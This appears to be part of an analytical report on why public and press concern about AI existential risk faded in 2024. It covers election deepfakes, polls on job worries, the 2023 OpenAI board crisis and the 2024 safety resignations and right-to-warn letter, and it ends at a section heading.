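The searches and articles described so far all date from before 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the largest study to include that year, covers English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers started with links to more than 1.2 million articles containing any of 41 AI-related keywords. They kept only those from national news outlets with a usable rating for political bias, and could retrieve the text of 42,853. Most of the articles they couldn't retrieve were behind paywalls or had dead links, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably underrepresented. The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o list every negative effect of AI that each article reported and sort the effects into categories. The model found at least one negative effect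 in 16,312 of the 42,853 articles.

| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative effect, worldwide | Share in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| Content safety | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 6.7% |

An article can fall into more than one category. "Societal" includes lost jobs, financial instability, election misinformation and damage to journalism. "Existential" covers human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and loss of control leading to war. Among the societal risks, economic ones alone appeared in about a quarter of the articles, three and a half times as many as existential risk. These percentages leave out articles that reported no negative effect, so they make existential risk look more common in AI news than it was. Worldwide, about 1,180 articles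 mentioned existential risk, which is 7.2 percent of the 16,312 that reported a negative effect but less than 3 percent of all 42,853.

Existential risk had its highest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent. Small differences like these may not mean much, because GPT-4o often disagreed with human readers about which category an effect belonged to. The researchers kept only categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the examples that people identified.

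The study still can't show whether attention faded, because its main results combine all 34 months. Suppose, in round numbers, that 2,000 of 16,000 articles appeared in 2022 and 7,000 in each of the next two years. If 7 percent of each year's articles mentioned existential risk, the total would be 1,120. It would be almost the same if the share had been 2 percent in 2022, 12 percent in 2023 and 3.4 percent in 2024. Coverage would have stayed level from 2023 to 2024 in the first case and fallen by more than two-thirds in the second. A monthly breakdown of the same articles would distinguish the two.

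Two tallies of harm from AI give figures by year, although neither counts existential risk separately. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that reports of AI-related incidents in the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports, rose 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate they more than doubled in two years. If the number of stories about existential risk had stayed the same, it would have fallen by more than half relative to reports of harm that had already happened.

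The other tally comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. A note on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's data, instead described the rate relative to all AI events as stable. The two statements may cover different dates, and a change of method makes the long-term trend uncertain. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the current procedure dates from November 2024, and staff are still relabelling older events to match. The monitor also counts very different things together, from a deepfake shopping scam to a forecast of job losses in Germany, so a stable or falling total share could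 hide either a rise or a much larger fall in stories about extinction.

None of these studies and tallies tracks stories about existential risk month by month through 2024, so they can't show whether coverage of it declined further that year. Measuring this would be fairly easy. On 8 June 2023, a writer for a University of Nottingham blog searched the news database Nexis for "existential risk" together with AI and found over 2,000 articles. Running that search for each month of 2023 and 2024, alongside a search for all AI stories, would give the number of stories about existential risk and their share of AI coverage. The search would also need to include the word "extinction", because the extinction statement doesn't contain the phrase "existential risk".

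## Did deepfakes, elections and jobs take the attention away?

In 2024 the risk of extinction from AI had to compete for press coverage with AI problems that seemed much closer. More than 2 billion people in at least 50 countries voted that year, according to a count quoted in Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections*. By then anyone with a laptop could make a deepfake, a convincing fake image, recording or video of someone doing or saying something they hadn't. Deepfakes of candidates were easy to picture, and the danger was tied to a known election date. The displacement claim is that newspapers, with limited reporters and pages, covered loss of control of AI less because they were covering stories like these, so readers came across extinction less often and thought about it less. In the jobs version of the claim, people stopped worrying about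 extinction because they had started worrying about losing their jobs.

Competition from other topics can't explain why attention to AI risk began to fade. Search interest in existential risk had already fallen back by late 2023, and so had much of the concern that YouGov measured. The elections could still have kept attention low, or pushed it lower, but only if stories about deepfakes replaced stories about extinction. Editors could instead have made room for deepfakes by cutting stories on unrelated subjects, such as interest rates. AI coverage had also grown several times over after ChatGPT's launch, so the space for it wasn't fixed.

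### The deepfake scare

Reporters had plenty of deepfakes to cover in early 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January, voters received automated phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. A New Orleans street magician made the recording, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and he said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who hired him. Later in January, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. Donald Trump shared different pictures during the campaign, which suggested that Swift and her fans supported him.

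Institutions responded at about the same time. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces", as Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI promised to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

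Voters were also worried about deepfakes. The left-leaning polling group Data for Progress surveyed 1,225 likely American voters between 2 and 5 February. According to Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), 47 percent were very concerned and 33 percent somewhat concerned about deepfakes of candidates in the November election, with almost no difference between the parties. Data for Progress' *Voters Overwhelmingly Believe in Regulating Deepfakes and the Use of Artificial Intelligence* adds that at least 85 percent of Democrats, of independents and of Republicans backed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a March poll on AI's effect on ten sectors, respondents rated politics worst, with 50 percent calling the effect negative and 14 percent positive.

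The public did worry about deepfakes, but the worry was not new in 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (June 2024) dated the press "panic" over election deepfakes to the spring of 2023, when Republicans answered Biden's re-election announcement with an AI-generated advertisement. The advertisement appeared in April, between the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. Newspapers took up deepfakes and extinction within weeks of each other and had space for both.

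YouGov has asked several times how concerned Americans are about possible effects of AI. The table gives the share who were "very concerned".

| Possible effect of AI | August 2023 | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 60% | 58% | 63% |
| Political propaganda | 55% | 52% | – |
| Replacement of human jobs | 50% | 48% | – |

If deepfakes had replaced extinction in people's minds, worry about deepfakes should have grown while worry about extinction shrank. YouGov found that worry about deepfakes was already high in August 2023 and two points lower in March 2025, a difference well within sampling error. It could have risen during the election campaign and fallen again before the second poll. In the three months after March 2025, concern about extinction rose by six points and the share of people very concerned about deepfakes rose by five, though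 the deepfake change is just inside the margin of error. These polls show no sign that one worry grew at the other's expense.

### What AI did to the elections

The most systematic monitoring came from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers looked for AI-made content that had spread widely during a campaign, then for signs that it had changed the result. TechInformed reported that by May 2024 they had found signs of AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. They then followed the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes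 in Britain and 11 in the French and European elections combined.

A study of France published by DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, also found few cases of AI use, identifying 14 in 482 news articles from January to mid-July 2024. In Britain, most of the viral misleading content came from members of the public, many of whom said they meant it as satire or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation*.

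Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a law firm's summary of the final CETaS report, describes the volume of deepfakes in the American election as far higher than in earlier elections that year but still moderate. CETaS had analysts track how three well-known deepfakes spread. One was a parody video of Kamala Harris, which peaked after Elon Musk reposted it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and none appeared to be bots. Another showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Of the ten most influential accounts that spread it, three belonged to American news organisations and one to a fact-checking group. These four exposed more people to the video by reporting that it was fake.

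Sam Stockwell, who led the research, told a parliamentary committee that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI disinformation meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. He gives two reasons in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*: deepfakes were rare compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed them mostly agreed with the message already. However, 48 percent of Americans in one survey felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate, though people are poor judges of what changed their vote.

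Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion after examining all 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected worldwide. In 39 cases, they found no intent to deceive. Candidates had translated their speeches, for instance, and one who had lost his voice to laryngitis cloned it to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, using an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common in the American election as AI-generated content.

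The *Wired* collection is probably incomplete, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 election deepfakes, although it started counting in September 2023. Their cost argument is also about making one fake at a time, and AI matters more to someone who wants thousands. They reply that making more misinformation doesn't create more readers for it. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why so much of the content was openly AI-made or promotional. Influencers and political consultants feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so they made the AI obvious or used it to flatter their own side.

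None of these researchers could measure votes directly, and Stockwell wants social media companies to give researchers better access to their data. But analysts at the Munich Security Conference, where the companies had made their promise in February, reached much the same conclusion. Carr and Köhler (2024) wrote in *AI-pocalypse Now* that AI disinformation had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected".

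### Whether a false alarm hurt other warnings

People who heard in January that deepfakes might wreck the elections, and saw in November that they hadn't, might trust the next warning about AI less. Some commentators encouraged that reaction. *AI Isn't Destabilizing Elections*, a Reason magazine article on Kapoor and Narayanan's findings, opens with "Artificial intelligence pessimists, take note". CETaS also worried about exaggeration. Stockwell told the committee about a British candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. Rumours spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. In *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025), the centre's director, Alexander Babuta, says that fear of interference can damage democracy as much as the malicious content itself.

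The failure of deepfakes to swing an election is almost no evidence of whether people could control a much more capable AI, but voters may have lumped the two dangers together. The pause letter had given them some reason to, because it raised propaganda and loss of control side by side. Preparation may also have helped make the warnings look wrong by preventing some of the harm. The fine for the Biden call may have deterred imitators, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions late in the American campaign.

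There is little evidence that the deepfake warnings made the public distrust other warnings about AI. People would first have had to decide that the deepfake warnings were wrong, yet four months after the American election, 58 percent still told YouGov they were very concerned about deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan note that similar fears before the 2020 election and after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023 also largely failed to come true, and the worry returned each time.

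The best hint of lost credibility comes from YouGov's poll three weeks after that election, by which time Americans had become more hopeful about AI's effect on society. Relief could have played a part, but if so it was brief, because most of the improvement had gone by March 2025. The timing is also a problem, because Axios reported that the doomers had lost in May 2024, before the British and American elections and before CETaS published its results on either. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling half of a group what CETaS found, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone about extinction from AI, but nobody seems to have done this.

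The relief may also have been premature. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, November 2025) described more sophisticated disinformation in elections in 2025, along with attempts to lower turnout and feed false data to chatbots.

### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best experiments on whether one AI risk distracts from another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the same complaint as the search analysis, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes.

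| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introductory text. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three ratings.

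The table shows how much reading about existential risks changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

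Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the number of tests. Three results in the table remain significant after the correction, and all are increases: the two for existential risks and the +0.18 for immediate harms in Study 1. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42 in Study 2, narrowly misses the corrected threshold. In the larger Study 3, the same measure moved slightly in the opposite direction.

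Reading about extinction therefore made people take it more seriously but did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This fits the search data, in which interest in existential risk seemed to do little to reduce interest in other AI topics.

Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage lasts for months. A front page also has room for only one lead story, even though its readers can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar point. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

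### The opposite direction

Like the search analysis, the experiments test whether attention to speculative dangers reduces attention to present harms. The displacement explanation depends on the opposite effect, which may differ in size. A story about a fake phone call may draw attention away from a speculative danger more easily than the other way around.

The data from Study 3 can partly answer this question. One group read only about immediate risks, and all four groups rated existential risks, so a researcher could compare that group's ratings with the control group's. If immediate risks draw attention away from existential ones, the group that read about immediate risks should give lower ratings. The article gives no estimate of this difference, but the data are in a public archive.

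The published results allow an estimate of the smallest effect the comparison could detect. On the ten-point scale, existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.31, with a P-value of 0.04 before correction. That P-value puts the effect about 2.05 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.31 / 2.05, or 0.15. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.15, or about 0.3 points. If the groups were of similar size, the reverse comparison would have about the same margin. It could detect displacement of half a point but would probably miss a tenth of a point.

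Even a clear answer would be about concern, and concern isn't what the displacement claim is mainly about. Testing the newsroom step would take an experiment on editors. Suppose researchers recruit 200 editors, give each of them ten story proposals and ask them to choose five. Every editor's list includes a new warning about extinction from AI. For half of them, chosen at random, the list also includes an election deepfake, and for the others a museum theft takes its place. Say 40 of the 100 editors with the museum theft choose the extinction story, but only 25 of the 100 with the deepfake do. The difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of

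1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 100 ) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. That would be decent evidence that editors treat one AI story as a substitute for another. If the shares came out equal, deepfakes would be competing with extinction no more than any other news does.

Without such an experiment, the election calendar offers a rougher test. Nobody has published the monthly counts needed to compare coverage in countries with and without a national election in 2024. But if campaigns drew attention away from extinction, that attention should have recovered after the votes. US polls don't show a quick recovery, at least in concern, which barely changed between December 2024 and March 2025. Elections don't always displace the subject either, since warnings about AI were on American front pages in September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections.

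### Worry about jobs

Jobs seem more likely than deepfakes to have drawn attention away from AI risk, because losing a job affects people directly. YouGov has asked employed Americans whether they are concerned that AI will eliminate their job or cut their hours or pay, and whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in their industry.

| Date of poll | Concerned about own job, hours or pay | Expect fewer jobs in their industry |
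|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | 29% |
| July 2023 | 35% | 41% |
| March 2024 | 35% | 43% |
| August 2024 | 34% | 48% |
| December 2024 | 28% | – |
| June 2025 | 35% | 31% |

Workers' worry about their own jobs did not rise while concern about extinction was falling. It was flat through August 2024. YouGov found a lower figure in December, but its summary of that poll mentions jobs and hours and not pay, so the question may have changed slightly. If the drop was real, it is evidence against the idea that worry about jobs replaced concern about extinction, because concern about extinction was also at its lowest that month and both had risen again by June 2025.

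The line probably stayed flat because few people had seen anyone lose a job to AI. In August 2024, only 2 percent of Americans told YouGov they had lost work or pay to AI, and 71 percent knew of nobody who had.

The share of people who were pessimistic about whole industries fits the jobs version better, since it rose from 29 to 48 percent. But 12 of those 19 points came between March and July 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. The rise from March to August 2024 was only five points, which is within the margin of error of 5.4 points that would apply even if every respondent in those two polls had been employed.

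The fall to 31 percent by June 2025 is stranger. It came as concern about extinction was recovering, which would fit if worry about jobs had been displacing that concern and then eased. But the two worries later rose together. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a faster rise on a similar question, from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. By that spring, concern about extinction was almost back to its 2023 level.

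Many people must fear both for jobs and for humanity's future. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 58 percent thought it could put the future of humankind at risk, according to Quartz's *In the age of AI, most Americans fear for their jobs*. Those shares add up to 129 percent, so at least 29 percent of respondents gave both answers.

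## The OpenAI board crisis and the turn against 'doomers'

Deepfakes and elections competed with the extinction warning for news coverage, while the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 hurt the reputation of people who took the warning seriously. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and took him back within five days. Many commentators blamed the crisis on directors who were too afraid of AI. The evidence mostly contradicts that account, but it came out months or years later.

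### Five days in November

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 they restructured it to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control and its independent directors held no shares. The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors, even Microsoft, which had put in $13 billion.

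OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then quit the company.

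Microsoft soon announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, as Good Morning America recounted. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to join them unless the directors resigned. On Monday Sutskever signed the staff letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*.

Employees had several reasons to want Altman back. The dismissal had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion, as Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* points out. Toner later said that staff were told the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him.

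On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor as chairman, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

### The story of a safety coup

The board had given only one line of explanation, so commentators speculated about its motive. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wondering whether this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup". EA is effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on AI existential risk, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down. The word "coup" may have spread partly from Altman's side. According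 to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified in 2026 that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) gave the most detailed version, counting three directors with deep ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. The evidence of D'Angelo's ties was much weaker. He had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. He had also voiced similar concerns about AI.

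Obsolete replied that none of the long-time effective altruists its author asked considered D'Angelo one of them. His name had never appeared on the movement's online forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Toner and McCauley also could not have dismissed Altman without both D'Angelo and Sutskever, because a majority of the six-member board was four.

One remark by Toner did support the coup story. After the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange under oath in October 2025 and remembered her putting it even more directly, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Her answer made some sense for a board whose duty was to humanity and not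 to shareholders, but it is unlikely to have reassured employees who were about to sell their shares. Because she said it after the dismissal, it is weak evidence of why the board acted.

### What later evidence says about the board's reasons

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI reported that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, and that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's one-line statement had accurately described its reasons, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

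There is reason for caution about the review, because it was overseen by Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and the company published only a summary. But the dismissed directors broadly agree with its main point. In May 2024 Toner said that the four had stopped believing what Altman told them, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not disclosed that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that two executives had come to the directors in October 2023 with screenshots that they said showed him lying and manipulating people.

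Sutskever's evidence is especially useful because he had since changed sides and had no obvious wish to defend the old board. His 52-page memo to the independent directors began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other, and he believed at the time that they should dismiss Altman. But most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked several of her claims with the people concerned. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale also criticised the haste and the failure to let Altman respond. The evidence therefore supports the November 2023 criticism of the board's competence better than the criticism of its motives.

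Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

The directors' concerns about trust and safety overlapped, however. One of Toner's complaints was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell whether they worked. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever testified at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. A director could hold that view without thinking that any existing product was dangerous or that the company was moving too fast. In the coup story, by contrast, people who feared extinction had tried to halt AI development.

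### From one boardroom to a whole movement

Effective altruism was an easy target because it had already been damaged by the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known figures and donors, and by the time of the OpenAI crisis he had been convicted of fraud. Roberts opened by noting that scandals in successive Novembers had each centred on a man named Sam. Semafor said the movement's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms" and called the backlash its second major crisis in a year.

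Investors made the argument more bluntly. Vinod Khosla, who says he was the first venture investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed free doctors for everyone. In December, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying they had applied "the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". Reid Hoffman, another early investor, also welcomed Altman's return but called the dismissal simply "a failure of board governance". Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could agree with that criticism, because it is about how the directors did their job.

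Khosla extended the blame from four directors to a set of beliefs. This is a weak argument about existential risk, because a badly handled dismissal is not evidence of whether people could control a much more capable AI. It is a stronger argument about whom to trust with power over the technology. Even some supporters of effective altruism accepted the second argument. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions to the movement's organisations, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". If boards can't be relied on to restrain AI companies, one possible conclusion is that governments should do it. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* also accepted that the board had botched its job, but noted that it existed because OpenAI's founders had not wanted a single for-profit company to control superintelligence.

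Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible, gained most from the episode. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism. The idea predated the crisis, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued much the same in essays that year, but the crisis gave its followers a simple story in which cautious people had nearly wrecked the industry's most successful start-up. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a hostile commentary, called the outcome a "resounding victory" for them. Six months later Axios wrote that accelerationists were "calling the shots" in the industry.

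Altman came back because OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs, so calling his return a victory for an online movement gives the movement too much credit. But his return did change who held power inside the company. Three of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats, and when Sutskever left in May 2024, Axios described him as OpenAI's last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. More of the company's safety staff resigned that year.

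The crisis seems to have had a modest effect on effective altruism's own members. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that members rated their satisfaction with the community at 6.77 out of 10 in the winter after the OpenAI crisis, compared with 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. The drop can't all be attributed to the crisis, because a year of other events separates the two surveys.

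### Whether the wider public turned

The crisis came too late to have started the fade. Google searches for existential risk had fallen back by late 2023, and YouGov already found lower concern about extinction on 20 November, the fourth day of the crisis. That poll came before Altman's return and most of the commentary, but the further drop by the following March was small enough to be due to chance. The crisis could have lowered concern by a few more points, but the polls were not precise enough to detect a change that small.

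Attention to AI risk surged after the collapse of FTX, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out within seven months of it. This suggests that a scandal around effective altruism was not enough by itself to discredit warnings about AI. The comparison is rough because Bankman-Fried's fraud had nothing to do with AI, and the OpenAI crisis may have done more damage for that reason. It's also possible that the first scandal mattered only once a second one seemed to confirm it.

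The backlash could have directly lowered public concern only if a fair number of people knew what it was about, and few did. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* reported that, just before the crisis, only about 3 percent of Americans had heard of effective altruism once researchers checked their answers, and about 1 percent passed a stricter check. If 46 percent of that 3 percent were worried about extinction, the same share as in the general public, and all of them changed their minds, national concern would fall by 0.03 × 46, or about 1.4 points, compared with the ten-point fall that YouGov measured.

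Even people who knew of effective altruism had not clearly turned against it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies the movement, surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024. *Pulse 2024* reports that 51 percent of those who passed the stricter check viewed effective altruism positively and 38 percent negatively. If only about 1 percent of the sample passed, as in 2023, those figures come from around 50 people and have a margin of error of about 14 points. They can't rule out a large loss of support, particularly as there is no comparable figure from before the crisis.

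The one poll that asked about the crisis gives no support to the idea that voters had joined the backlash, though even people who didn't know the term "effective altruism" could have concluded that directors worried about AI had nearly destroyed the company behind ChatGPT. On 29 and 30 November 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates regulation, asked Americans what Altman's dismissal and return meant for AI rules. A majority said the events increased the need for regulation, according to the institute's *New Poll*. Respondents also had a negative view of effective accelerationism after hearing its principles. The pollster's own position and its explanation of those principles may have influenced the answers.

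The crisis arguably helped people who wanted AI governed more strictly, because it put the obscure question of who can overrule the head of an AI company into the general news for a week. When Toner told her story on a TED podcast in May 2024, the host took it as a sign that good intentions and self-regulation weren't enough, and then turned to the need for laws. It is hard to say how far this reached. Xian and colleagues' count of news about generative AI stops on 18 November 2023, one day after the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that in spring 2026, before Musk's lawsuit came to trial, fewer of the San Francisco Bay Area residents in the jury pool knew who Altman was than knew who Musk was, although some were familiar with ChatGPT. A reader who followed the crisis every day would have learned a good deal about boards, share sales and Microsoft, but probably not much about the risk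 of human extinction.

The evidence for a turn against "doomers" therefore comes mainly from technology and policy circles. The turn could still have reached the public indirectly, if executives stopped repeating the warning or reporters stopped treating the people who gave it as credible. Testing that would mean comparing whom reporters quoted about existential risk before and after November 2023. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had reason to use the crisis against the doomers, didn't mention it in her review of 2024 for Techdirt. She attacked effective altruism for its spending on AI existential risk, which she put at $1.6 billion, and both of her cautionary tales were about legislation.

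## Why the 2024 OpenAI resignations and the right-to-warn letter did not revive concern

Six months after the board crisis, many of OpenAI's safety researchers began to resign, and some warned the public as they left. Warnings from insiders make news and can revive attention, as Hinton's resignation from Google did a year earlier. This time, no poll detected a lasting effect on public concern.

### May to September 2024

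Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman and then changed sides, announced on 14 May that he was leaving. In his farewell post he said he was confident that the company would make AGI safe and good for people, and he gave no warning about its risks (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Jan Leike was much blunter, writing on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far smarter than people. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power over four years, but Leike said his researchers had sometimes struggled to get enough for their work. Fortune (2024)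 reported that five people familiar with the team supported his account and said the shortage had worsened after the board crisis.

Vox then revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Altman apologised on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Four days later Vox had documents signed by Altman and other executives, as Gizmodo reported.

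On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the right-to-warn letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It lists risks from entrenched inequality to "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

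1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it financially;
2. to provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, in a letter of 1 July, asked its chair to act against agreements that discourage employees from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. On 17 September a Senate subcommittee heard four witnesses: Helen Toner,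 a former OpenAI director; William Saunders, who had signed the right-to-warn letter; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024).

### The verdict in Axios

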